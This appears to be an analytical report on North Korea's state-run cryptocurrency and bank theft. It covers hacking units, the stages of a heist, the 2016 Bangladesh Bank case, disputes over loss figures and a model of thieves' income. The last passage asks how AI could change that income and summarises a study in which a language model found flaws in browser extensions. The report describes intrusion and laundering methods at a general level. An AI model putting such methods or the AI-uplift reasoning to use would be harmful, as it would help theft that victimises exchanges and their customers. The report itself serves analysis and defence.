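# North Korea's financial hacking and how AI could change its economics

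## North Korea's hackers, cryptocurrency and the stages of a theft

North Korea's government runs hacking units that steal money. Their first large targets were banks. Since about 2017 they have mostly targeted companies that hold cryptocurrency, digital money that people can send to one another without a bank, and the sums stolen have grown into the billions of dollars. On or about 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*; North Korea denied it. The thieves worked so fast that Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, asked what AI might add to an operation that already works this well. The answer depends on which parts of a theft are hard for the thieves, which in turn depends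 on who they are and how cryptocurrency moves.

### Why a state steals money

The UN Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear and missile programmes. Its resolutions freeze the assets of the bodies behind those programmes, ban arms sales and oblige other countries to send North Korean workers home, which leaves few lawful ways to earn dollars. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which uses the abbreviation of the country's official name, reports that around 2017, as sanctions tightened and the economy worsened, the government began to concentrate on cryptocurrency companies, which held a great deal of money behind immature security. The report comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, that took up the work after the UN's own panel of experts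 disbanded.

The team estimates that cryptocurrency theft brought in about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024. The estimate uses the coins' value when they were stolen and doesn't subtract laundering losses, so the government probably received less. Cryptocurrency theft's share was lower than in 2023, even though the thieves stole more, because arms sales and other business with Russia had grown.

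Officials say the stolen money pays for weapons. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said in July 2022 that cyber activity covered up to a third of the cost of the missile programme, and in 2023 she said it covered half. According to NK News' *Cybercrime funds half of North Korea's missile program, US official says*, she did not explain the change, though a spokesperson told CNN that the new figure was accurate. A March 2024 figure of up to 40%, which DW's *How crypto heists help North Korea fund its nuclear program* (2024) attributes to the findings of the UN panel, covers all programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The three figures do not show a trend because they are not all shares of the same thing, and North Korea publishes no weapons budget to check them against. Money is also interchangeable, so stolen funds spent on fuel free up other funds for missiles.

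Better evidence supports the simpler claim that theft helps the weapons programmes. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found North Korean officials using cryptocurrency in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions. The agency that employs the main hacking units has also traded arms through front companies. However, many of the team's footnotes cite only information from a participating state, and the participating states enforce the sanctions. The team says it checked its material against several sources.

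### The units and their names

Most of the hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. *The Country Without Internet That Became the World's Cybercrime Empire* (Kahan, 2026), a Hebrew article for the news site ynet, gives estimates of 1,800 to 7,000 skilled hackers, a range that suggests how little outsiders know. Teams in the 110 Research Institute, part of the agency's 3rd Bureau, do most of the stealing. The 3rd Bureau's other teams mainly spy, though some also extort ransoms.

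The names used in the news for North Korean hacking groups come from security companies outside the country. These companies group together break-ins that share code, servers or habits and label each group, so a North Korean team may have several labels or share one with other teams. Lazarus is the loosest label. It dates from an analysis of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the security researcher samczsun recounts in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* that the media came to use it for North Korean hacking in general. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team uses it only for four groups inside the 110 Research Institute. APT38 was the label for the financial thieves among them, a specialised team that the agency set up in 2016 or 2017, after other units had succeeded in robbing banks. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a term for well-resourced hackers, usually backed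 by a state.) Analysts now split APT38 into two groups, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore.

TraderTraitor took roughly nine-tenths of the cryptocurrency that North Korea stole between January 2024 and September 2025, according to the team's figures. The FBI's notice about the theft from the exchange Bybit, *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), uses the name for a "specific North Korean malicious cyber activity", not for an office. Security companies track the same activity as Jade Sleet or UNC4899.

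The evidence separates the groups less clearly than this scheme does. In *Assessed Cyber Structure and Alignments of North Korea in 2023*, Barnhart, Larsen and colleagues (2023) at Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, found the groups sharing tools and servers. They suspected that some operators, the people who carry out the work, even shared workstations, and suggested only that TraderTraitor "may be the work of" people who had earlier worked as APT38. Experts also disagree on details. An older Mandiant map on Google Cloud placed a group called Andariel under Lab 110, another name for the 110 Research Institute, while the sanctions monitors put it in a different office. The monitors attribute the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank to a group called Temp.Hermit, while samczsun attributes it to APT38.

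North Korea also has thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs with foreign companies, often under false identities, and send their pay home. They belong to different bodies from the hackers, chiefly the Munitions Industry Department, which oversees the missile programme. But the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also blames IT workers for ten thefts in 2024 and 2025, the largest worth about $6 million.

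### How cryptocurrency moves

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers. Many computers each keep a copy and follow the same rules for adding entries, and their owners do not need to know or trust one another. On the main blockchains, anyone can read the ledger. It lists addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names, so an outsider can follow a coin from address to address without learning who controls any of them.

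A wallet is software or hardware that holds the secret keys controlling cryptocurrency. To move coins, the owner signs the transfer by using a key to produce a digital signature, which anyone can verify but nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The computers that keep the ledger check that the signature is valid, but they cannot check whether the signer understood or wanted the transfer.

Most people leave their keys with an exchange, a company that holds and trades cryptocurrency for its customers. An exchange keeps some coins in a hot wallet, which stays online for daily withdrawals, and others in a cold wallet, which goes online only when staff need to move funds. Large transfers often require several signatures. The Indian exchange WazirX required four, three from its own staff and one from Liminal, an outside firm that helped to guard the wallet. Thieves still took about $230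 million in July 2024. Investigators found no sign of a break-in on the three staff devices. Researchers suspect that the thieves altered the request on its way to the signers, who approved what looked like a routine transfer but actually gave the thieves control of the wallet.

The WazirX signers had unknowingly changed a smart contract, a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is trading and lending run by such programs instead of by a company. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking up coins on the first and issuing matching ones on the second. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar.

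A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment can ask the receiving bank to hold it, but a blockchain has no equivalent institution to ask. Anyone can see a transfer on the public ledger, but once the network has accepted it and added later entries on top of it, there are only two ways to return the coins. Someone can sign a new transfer with the thief's key, or those who maintain the ledger can agree to rewrite its history, which they almost never do.

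Companies can still intervene at certain points. Exchanges can refuse deposits from known addresses, and stablecoin issuers can often freeze their coins. Kahan reports that issuers such as Tether and Circle froze between $2.7 billion and $3 billion after the Binance theft. Several other services said they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

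### Five stages

A theft of this kind has five stages.

1. Choosing and reaching a target. The thieves pick a company, or a supplier to that company, and find an employee who will answer a message.
2. Gaining access. They get into a computer system, most often by social engineering, which means deceiving a person who has access.
3. Authorising the transfer. They get the blockchain to accept a transfer to themselves, by using stolen keys, deceiving the signers or exploiting a flaw in a smart contract.
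4. Moving the funds. They split the coins up, swap them for other kinds and send them across bridges, to get ahead of any freeze and to blur the trail.
5. Cashing out. They exchange the coins for ordinary money or goods, often through private dealers in China.

Moving the funds and cashing out together make up laundering.

In the spring of 2024 a TraderTraitor operator posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted an employee of Ginco, a firm that provided cold-wallet storage to the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin. The operator sent files disguised as a pre-interview test, and when the employee opened them, the thieves gained access to Ginco's internal network. In May they altered transfer requests from DMM Bitcoin and sent themselves coins worth about $308 million. The exchange never recovered and announced in December that it would close.

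The thieves may leave the laundering to others. Michael Barnhart, who now tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen coins almost immediately to Chinese launderers, for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, the thieves give up part of the value, and the launderers take on the risk that the coins will be frozen.

A bottleneck is the stage that most limits how much a campaign earns. Suppose a group can break into ten exchanges a year but has only enough specialists to attempt a transfer at two of them. A tool that doubles the number of break-ins will add little to the group's income, because its only benefit is a wider choice of victims. If a tool instead lets the same specialists attempt four transfers, income could double. The launderers may then be unable to keep up, which would make laundering the new bottleneck.

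Uplift is the improvement AI gives an attacker over what the attacker could do without it. A model that writes convincing messages in English therefore gives a lot of uplift to an operator who writes English badly and very little to one who writes it well. Automation alone does not prove uplift. After the Binance theft, Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing company Elliptic, publicly described the laundering as "on autopilot", but Greig reports that he thought it was probably ordinary automation under human oversight, not an AI agent.

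### Attribution and denial

Investigators link thefts by recognizing malware, servers and methods from earlier cases, and by tracing stolen coins on the blockchain. If coins from a new theft arrive at an address that already holds coins from an earlier one, the same party probably controls both sets of coins. Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs do this tracing commercially. Barnhart's account of quick handovers suggests a weakness in the method, because a wallet that receives coins from several thefts late in the trail could belong to a launderer who serves several thieves.

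The FBI usually makes the public accusation, sometimes with partners. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) reported that the FBI and Japan's National Police Agency had blamed North Korea for the DMM Bitcoin theft. That accusation took almost seven months, compared with five days for Bybit and two for Binance. These notices are short. In the Bybit notice, the FBI says North Korea was responsible and asks companies to block the thieves' transactions, but doesn't lay out the evidence. Indictments and other criminal charges contain more detail because prosecutors have to name people and describe what they did. In 2018, the US Justice Department charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer linked to a North Korean front company, over the Sony attack and other intrusions.

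Investigators attribute thefts to North Korea partly because of its track record. samczsun, who was among the first responders to the Bybit theft, found the culprit easy to identify because only North Korea was known to have stolen billions from exchanges. The responders wrongly assumed that the thieves had infected the signers' computers, when they had broken into the supplier of the wallet software. Investigators seem to be on safer ground when they name the country than when they name the team. TRM Labs attributed two large thefts in April 2026 to North Korea but only one of them to TraderTraitor, and was still investigating which subgroup carried out the other, according to Roy in *North Korea denies TRM Labs data tying it to major crypto hacks*. Governments and companies also do not reach their conclusions separately, as the sanctions monitors drew up their list of thefts with Chainalysis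 and Mandiant.

North Korea rejects the accusations. On 3 May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson called them "absurd slander" about a cyber threat that did not exist, Reuters reported, citing state media. The ministry repeated the charge of a smear in August, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea says US-led cyber threat warnings are bid to smear its image* (2026). After the Binance theft, the denial came from a much more senior official, Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader. She called the FBI's announcement "a trite provocation", as Kim and Kim (2026) reported in *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*. Her statement of 2 November also described the accusation as a grave violation of North Korea's sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026). She hinted that the United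 States might profit from the recovered coins, and a South Korean official found it unusual that she had spoken at all, according to Yonhap's *N. Korean leader's sister blasts FBI's crypto theft probe as 'political provocation'* (2026). In the passages these outlets quote, the North Korean officials attack American motives but do not dispute a particular address or piece of malware, or name another thief.

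## From bank transfers to cryptocurrency: what was stolen, 2015 to 2026

Some of the best public evidence about how North Korea steals money concerns the 2016 attack on Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh. That February, hackers tried to take $951 million and got away with $81 million. The U.S. Department of Justice published the details in its 2018 criminal complaint against the programmer Park Jin Hyok. The reasons most of the attempt failed help explain why the thieves later preferred cryptocurrency.

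### The Bangladesh Bank theft

The hackers were researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they wrote to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and offering a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file behind the link, and by March the hackers had installed a program that let them back into the network.

They then waited almost a year. In May 2015 accomplices opened four accounts under fictitious names at a Manila branch of RCBC, a large Philippine bank. Each account held $500 and sat idle until the theft. White and Lee suggest in *The Lazarus heist*, a BBC history of the case, that the hackers needed the time to arrange a route for the money, which would mean that preparing the cash-out took longer than breaking in.

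Inside the bank, the hackers sought access to the computers it used for SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks send each other payment instructions. From those computers, they could impersonate bank staff and send orders with the usual authentication, without exploiting a flaw in SWIFT itself. They moved onto the bank's SWIFT system on 29 January 2016, after at least four attempts to log in. One failed attempt used the name of a South American currency exchange, another of their targets. The FBI agent who swore the complaint interpreted this as a mistake by people running several break-ins at once.

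The orders went out on the evening of Thursday 4 February, Dhaka time. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, New York's weekend had begun by the time anyone in Dhaka discovered the theft, and Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in Manila. The hackers had also disabled a printer that recorded each transfer on paper. Staff assumed it had broken down, as it had before, and did not see the orders until Saturday.

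### The checks that stopped most of it

Bangladesh Bank kept its dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which holds accounts for other countries' central banks. The New York Fed at first rejected all 35 of the hackers' orders because they lacked the names of correspondent banks, the intermediaries that pass a payment along. The hackers corrected the format and sent the orders again, and five of them, worth $101 million, went through automatically.

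A person might have noticed that those orders were odd. The Reuters reporters Das and Spicer found that Bangladesh Bank had sent the New York Fed only 285 payment orders in the eight months to January 2016, none of them to an individual. Most of the 35 orders sent in its name within a few hours were to individuals. But the New York Fed had no system for spotting unusual patterns in real time. Its staff checked orders for formatting, authentication and sanctions, and usually looked for other problems the next day.

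The sanctions check saved most of the money by luck. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The New York Fed held back 30 orders, worth about $850 million. According to Fortune (2016), the Fed said it had flagged them for sanctions review and only afterwards judged them potentially fraudulent. But the check was unreliable, as Das and Spicer found the word Jupiter in four of the five orders that the Fed had already paid.

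The hackers failed to steal another $20 million because they misspelled "foundation" in a payment to the Shalika Foundation, a Sri Lankan charity. Finextra's *Poor spelling thwarts Bangladesh Bank hackers* credits Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, with noticing the error, while the Justice Department credits the receiving bank in Sri Lanka.

These checks worked because the payments had to pass through several institutions, each with its own reasons for stopping one. Nobody had designed the checks to catch a thief using a central bank's own computers. The banks also failed to reach each other quickly. The New York Fed sent its queries through SWIFT, which the hackers had sabotaged in Dhaka, and Bangladesh Bank's emails, calls and fax went to contacts that the New York Fed staffed only on weekdays. Four days passed before the New York Fed told Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted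 the correspondent banks.

### Cashing out $81 million

By then the money was moving through Manila, where accomplices shifted it between the RCBC accounts, sent it to a remittance company and had it changed into pesos. About $50 million went into accounts at two casinos, the Solaire and the Midas. A Philippine Senate committee concluded that the other $31 million had gone to one Chinese man, though prosecutors later cleared him for lack of evidence.

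The accomplices gambled the money in casinos because it could not be traced once it had been exchanged for chips and cashed out. They booked private rooms, filled them with their own players and bet on baccarat for weeks. Baccarat is a simple game, and an experienced player can get back 90% or more of the stake. Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover casinos, and strict bank secrecy also hampered the Senate's inquiry, as Fortune (2016) reported. Investigators believe most of the money went to Macau and then to North Korea.

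Bangladesh Bank got back about $16 million from a man who had organised gambling trips to the Midas. That left the thieves with roughly seven cents for every dollar they requested, before paying their accomplices. By 2020 the courts had convicted only one person, the manager of the RCBC branch, according to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism. In Bangladesh, the deadline for the investigators' report slipped for the hundredth time in November 2026, the news site bdnews24.com reported.

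### Other banks and cash machines

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of Park and two alleged colleagues describes more bank thefts. The hackers sent about €2 million out of a Vietnamese bank in December 2015, two months before the Bangladesh theft. They then sent $104.1 million from an African bank in July 2016, $60.1 million from Far Eastern International Bank in Taiwan in October 2017, and $110 million from Bancomext, a Mexican state bank, in January 2018. In February 2019, they sent about $6.4 million and €7.1 million from a bank in Malta.

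North Korean hackers also stole from cash machines. In October 2018 they broke into the network of BankIslami, a Pakistani bank, and made it approve fraudulent withdrawals. Accomplices collected about $6.1 million from the machines.

The figures for bank transfers count what the hackers sent, which may be much more than they kept. The 2018 complaint mentions other banks that caught the intruders before any money moved or eventually got the transactions reversed. The indictment's often-quoted total of more than $1.3 billion is an even worse guide to income, because it covers what the group "attempted to steal or extort". About seven-tenths of that total comes from the Bangladesh attempt, and most of the money in that attempt never left New York.

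### Why the thieves moved to cryptocurrency

To rob a bank in this way, the thieves needed accounts at other banks and people to empty them. With cryptocurrency, they no longer needed the bank accounts, and they didn't need the people until later. According to the indictment, one of the group sent a deceptive message to an employee of a Slovenian cryptocurrency company on 4 December 2017. On 15 December, the group moved coins worth about $75 million from the company's wallets to its own. This was nearly as much as the group got from the Bangladesh theft, and it took eleven days from the message instead of a year. Some thefts took longer. The group began writing to employees of an Indonesian exchange in March 2018 and took $24.9 million from it in September.

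After the Binance theft, Brian Peretti, a former chief technology officer at the US Treasury, argued that regulation protects US bank deposits with layers of checks at both the sending and receiving institutions, meant to stop suspicious transfers and make them traceable. "I don't know how you can move $6 billion out of a bank," he said in Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026), adding that a blockchain made it a lot easier. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, credited traditional finance with "intentional friction".

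The Bangladesh theft supports Peretti only in part. Its size alone did not expose it, because the New York Fed handled about $800 billion of payments a day. The first layer of checks barely existed. A Bangladeshi police official told Das and Spicer that the central bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 switches to connect its SWIFT computers. The receiving branch had accepted fake driving licences. Peretti was speaking of US deposits, which may well have better protection, but in 2016 the number of layers mattered more than their quality, because a thief had to get past all of them. A cryptocurrency transfer needs only a valid signature, and the coins can go straight to a wallet the thief controls.

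Banks also became harder to rob. After the theft, the New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders. CertiK, a company that audits blockchain software, says in its *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* (2026) that security upgrades and SWIFT's central controls made such thefts difficult to repeat on a large scale. Cryptocurrency thefts tend to leave more of a trail, as Sabin notes, but the thieves accepted that drawback because the coins cross borders easily.

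The change from banks to cryptocurrency took several years, and the hackers were still robbing banks more than a year after the Slovenian theft. According to CertiK, their first cryptocurrency targets were exchanges that kept customers' coins in online wallets, such as Japan's Coincheck, which lost $530 million in 2018. As exchanges improved their security, the hackers turned to bridges and DeFi services, and later to the companies that supply exchanges with software.

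### Yearly and cumulative losses

Most of the loss figures in the news come from two tracing companies, Chainalysis and TRM Labs, which have a commercial interest in the size of the problem. In *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026), TRM Labs also urges exchanges to join its own alert network.

Chainalysis attributed at least $2.02 billion in thefts during 2025 to North Korea, $681 million more than in 2024, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025). Fortune (2025) put the 2023 figure at $660.5 million. For 2022, the table gives only the largest theft, $625 million from Ronin, a bridge built for an online game (Fortune, 2023).

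| Period | Loss attributed to North Korea | Source of the loss figure | Share of all cryptocurrency hack losses (TRM Labs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | – | – | under 10% in each year |
| 2022 | at least $625 million | Fortune | 22% |
| 2023 | $660.5 million | Fortune | 37% |
| 2024 | about $1.34 billion | Chainalysis, in The Record | 39% |
| 2025 | at least $2.02 billion | Chainalysis, in The Record | 64% |
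| January to April 2026 | $577 million | TRM Labs | 76% |
| October 2026, Binance only | more than $6.3 billion | FBI and US Secret Service, in Greig | – |

At the end of 2025 Chainalysis put North Korea's total cryptocurrency theft at $6.75 billion. News reports disagree about the period this covers. The Record dates it from 2022, while Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Steals Over $2bn in Crypto in 2025* (2025) says it covers a decade. The longer period fits the other figures better. Losses for 2023 to 2025 add up to about $4 billion, so if the total began in 2022, North Korea would have had to steal about $2.7 billion that year. Applying TRM's estimate of North Korea's share of 2022 thefts to the nearly $4 billion that all thieves took that year gives less than $900 million.

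After the Binance theft, Greig reported, Chainalysis held North Korea responsible for almost 90% of the year's hack losses and for more than $13 billion since 2021. Binance accounts for nearly half of that sum, which leaves about $6.7 billion for all other thefts since 2021. That split is roughly consistent with a statement by Ari Redbord of TRM Labs that North Korea had taken about as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined.

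### A few very large thefts

Most of the cryptocurrency North Korea steals comes from a few large thefts. TRM traced all $577 million that North Korea stole in the first four months of 2026 to two attacks, on the DeFi services Drift and KelpDAO. These made up 3% of all incidents in that period and 76% of the total value stolen. In 2025, by CertiK's count, North Korea was behind 79 of 656 incidents and took about 60% of the value stolen. The Bybit theft alone accounted for about three-quarters of what North Korea stole that year.

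Chainalysis also reports that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. An average is a poor measure of the typical theft when one theft is much larger than the rest, and Greig's report does not make clear whether Chainalysis included Binance. Binance, Drift, KelpDAO and the $387 million that the exchange Bitget says it lost to North Korean hackers in October 2026 add up to about $7.3 billion. If the average covers a total of that size, it implies about 39 attacks, and those other than Binance would average only about $25 million, half the 2021 figure. If Chainalysis left Binance out, the average implies about five attacks.

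TRM thinks North Korea's best teams attack no more often than before but choose richer targets. But its earlier figures include many small attacks. In August 2023 it counted 30 North Korean hacks since January, worth about $200 million in all, an average of less than $7 million each. Either North Korea now makes fewer small attacks, or TRM's recent summary mostly covers the elite teams rather than the smaller ones.

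CertiK, by contrast, argues that the many small thefts together rival the giant ones in value, but its figures for 2025 don't support this. Bybit lost $1.5 billion, while the other 78 incidents total about $560 million. CertiK may be right that the main counts miss hundreds of thefts from individuals and small projects, but those thefts would have to be worth a great deal in total to close the gap.

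### Why the counts differ

Analysts differ in how much evidence they require before blaming North Korea. One who waits for the FBI to attribute a theft will have a shorter list than one who accepts a victim's word, as with Bitget, or a match with earlier laundering. TRM's figures imply that North Korea stole about $1.7 billion in 2025, some $300 million less than Chainalysis's minimum. Outsiders can't easily work out why the figures differ. Andrew Fierman, Chainalysis's head of national security intelligence, declined to tell The Record which other incidents were included in the 2025 total.

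Estimates of North Korea's share of global losses vary even more, because analysts also disagree about the total. TRM put all cryptocurrency hack losses in 2025 at just over $2.7 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*, while Chainalysis put them at $3.4 billion. Chainalysis includes $713 million stolen from individuals' wallets, roughly the difference between the two totals. Excluding those thefts raises North Korea's share in Chainalysis's data from about 60% to 76%. For early 2026, CertiK and TRM attributed similar amounts to North Korea, $621 million and $577 million. CertiK's figure was 55% of global losses and TRM's was 76%, because CertiK counted about $1.1 billion in losses worldwide, while TRM's figures imply about $760 million. CertiK's count may also run somewhat later into the year.

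Loss figures also depend on cryptocurrency prices. Analysts usually value coins on the day of the theft, but the thieves may sell them much later for more or less. Within a week of the Bybit theft, Fortune noted that the price of ether, the main coin stolen, had fallen 27% since the start of the year. A change in price can also look like a change in criminal activity, because the same number of stolen coins is worth more in a year of high prices. Fortune attributed the drop in hacking losses in 2023 largely to lower cryptocurrency prices.

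Published totals may also miss small thefts. CertiK cites the independent researcher Taylor Monahan's count of $6.75 billion stolen in 263 incidents between 2016 and early 2026, and suggests that mainstream reports miss hundreds of smaller cases. But Chainalysis gave the same total at the end of 2025. If Monahan's list were much fuller, its total should be larger, unless the extra thefts were very small or other differences between the two counts offset them.

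All this weakens the claim that North Korea steals more every year. The yearly totals do rise from 2023 to 2026, and disputes over a few hundred million dollars don't change that when one theft was $6.3 billion. But without the largest theft in each of the last three years (DMM Bitcoin, Bybit and Binance), about $1 billion remains for 2024, $500 million for 2025 and, counting only the big cases already named, $1 billion for 2026, which is not a steady rise. This test is harsh, since North Korea's best teams aim for very large thefts. Still, anyone who looks for the effect of AI in the yearly totals will be judging it mainly from one or two events.

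The size of the largest theft depends less on how analysts count than annual totals do. Bangladesh Bank lost $81 million in 2016, Coincheck $530 million in 2018, Ronin $625 million in 2022, Bybit $1.5 billion in 2025 and Binance more than $6.3 billion in 2026. Five cases are too few to predict the next one, but including small uncounted thefts or calculating annual totals differently would not change the order of these five by size.

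## What limits the income from theft

The $6.3 billion that thieves took from Binance is the exchange's loss, and North Korea will earn much less than that. Other companies froze a large part of the coins, launderers expect payment for moving the rest, and many earlier attempts earned nothing. A simple formula brings these costs together, so that a defender can see what holds the thieves back:

expected income = N × A × T × V × F × K − L

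| Term | Meaning | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| N | attempts in a year, each a campaign against one target | 58 at Binance in 2026; no good figure for all targets |
| A | chance that an attempt gets the thieves into the target's systems | no good figure |
| T | chance that, once inside, they get an unauthorised transfer accepted | no good figure |
| V | sum within reach of that transfer | at least $6.3 billion at Binance |
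| F | share of the stolen sum that nobody freezes | about 55% at Binance |
| K | share left after the launderers take their payment | no good figure |
| L | cost of labour | no good figure |

Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding. Thieves inside an exchange's office network may still be unable to reach its wallets, so T can be small even when A is large. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of cyberattacks in much the same way. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. These models estimate the victims' loss, so they don't need terms for freezing or launderers' fees.

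A defender who uses industry averages in the formula would overestimate what thieves can expect. An exchange that holds billions probably has better security than a small DeFi project, so multiplying the average chance of success by the average sum within reach would give too high a figure.

### What the public figures show

A co-founder of Binance reported 57 blocked attempts in 2026, for a total of 58 including the one that succeeded. The total depends on what the exchange counts as an attempt, since a single campaign can include hundreds of messages. A and T are blank because outsiders mostly see the successes, and nobody publishes a count of failures across the industry.

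The share that escaped freezing is easier to estimate. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) put the frozen coins at $2.7 billion, which leaves 57% of the total, while Kahan's upper figure of $3 billion leaves 52%. Either way, the thieves still control roughly $3.5 billion, but they have not cashed it all out. On 27 November, four weeks after the theft, AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) described them as only moving closer to cashing out some of the coins. The 55% is therefore the most they can keep, unless they somehow recover frozen coins.

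The only information about the launderers' payment is Barnhart's remark that they pay TraderTraitor a lump sum or a percentage. On $3.5 billion, every ten percentage points of commission would cost the thieves about $350 million.

The Bangladesh Bank thieves got about 8.5% of the money they requested. The requested total includes orders that the New York Fed never paid, so this percentage is not a clean estimate of F.

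### Fifty-eight attempts

Suppose that Binance's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that all 58 fail is then 0.99^58, or about 56%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 44%. With twice as many attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 69%, even if the defences stay the same.

44% of $3.5 billion is about $1.5 billion, and 69% is about $2.4 billion, before deducting the launderers' payment and wages. The formula as written would instead double the income, because it counts expected successes, including cases in which the thieves empty the same exchange twice. That is reasonable for attempts spread over many exchanges, but for a single exchange the chance of at least one success is a better measure.

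The 99% figure is an assumption. One success in 58 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to about 9% for the true success rate. Binance is also a biased example, because people ask how many attempts it blocked only after one has succeeded.

The weaker assumption is that the attempts are independent. All 58 targeted the same company, with many of the same staff, suppliers and checks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the exchange has a weakness that lets one in ten of the thieves' attempts succeed, and that without it every attempt fails. The average attempt still has a 99% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one success in 58 attempts is now only about 10%. Doubling the attempts hardly changes that, because if the weakness exists, the thieves have almost certainly succeeded by the 58th attempt.

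Each attempt also affects the next one's chance of success, because both sides learn from it. A failed approach can show the thieves which employees answer messages or which supplier the exchange relies on, making the next attempt more likely to work. The exchange, meanwhile, can block the servers it has seen and warn its staff, and nobody outside knows which side learns faster.

Extra attempts help the thieves most when they differ from earlier ones, because they don't fail for the same reasons. AI could add a great deal by finding a supplier or software flaw nobody had tried, but it may add little by sending the same false job offer to twice as many employees.

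### Why wages matter little

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes $7.4 billion of thefts to North Korea in 2026. If the state employs 7,000 skilled hackers, the top of Kahan's range, and each costs it $20,000 a year, its labour bill is $140 million, less than 2% of the year's thefts. The wage is a guess, but the total probably overstates the labour cost of theft because many of these people spy instead of stealing.

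AI that halved the wage bill would save $70 million. In the example above, doubling the attempts on a single exchange added about $850 million to the expected take. Even if the dependence between attempts removed nine-tenths of that gain, the remaining $85 million or so would exceed the saving in wages.

Saving on labour matters little only because the giant thefts bring in so much. In 2023, when North Korea stole about $660 million, the same labour bill would have been about a fifth of the total, and halving it would have been worthwhile.

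Skilled operators' time limits the income from theft more than their pay does. An operator who spends a month attacking one exchange can't spend that month on another, and a country under sanctions probably can't hire experienced replacements abroad at short notice. If AI takes over part of the operators' work, most of the benefit will come from the extra thefts they can attempt in the time saved.

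### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Nearly two billion people used the internet in 2010, often with poor security, but only a small fraction seemed to come to harm each year. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, proposed an explanation in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). Some attacks, such as spam, cost almost the same however many people they reach. Others take effort for each victim, so they reach far fewer people, and each victim has to be worth much more.

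An attacker whose attacks don't scale needs value that is concentrated in a few places and visible from outside. "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," Herley told a workshop in 2010, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010). Most people are protected because attacking them isn't worth the trouble.

The difficulty of finding victims worth attacking limits the income from many kinds of theft, but it doesn't protect cryptocurrency exchanges. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) shows how hard the search usually is. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to make a profit, the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among bad ones. Thieves who want exchanges can start from a short public list. Binance is widely known to hold billions of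 dollars, and anyone who has identified its addresses can read the balances on the public ledger. The thieves still have to find an employee they can trick, but the amount they could steal justifies a long search.

Herley also objected to treating access as money. Stolen bank passwords sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar because banks could reverse fraudulent transfers. To keep the money, a thief needed "mules", people who accepted a reversible transfer and forwarded the money in a way that banks could not reverse. Each mule could be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limited thieves' income, however many passwords they collected. Cryptocurrency removed that limit for North Korea, though the freezing of stolen funds has partly restored it.

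In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) examined how language models would change this trade-off. They calculated an attacker's return as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an attack on it. Attackers had been able to either put great effort into one rich target or use one crude attack on millions of victims. They argued that a model could combine these approaches by tailoring an attack to each of many victims.

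The researchers tested part of this on 200 Chrome browser extensions with so few users that a human attacker would hardly bother with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, which they considered too expensive for attackers at the time, but they expected prices to fall. They argued that the model's errors matter little, because an attacker who loses a tenth of his attempts to them loses only a tenth of his income.

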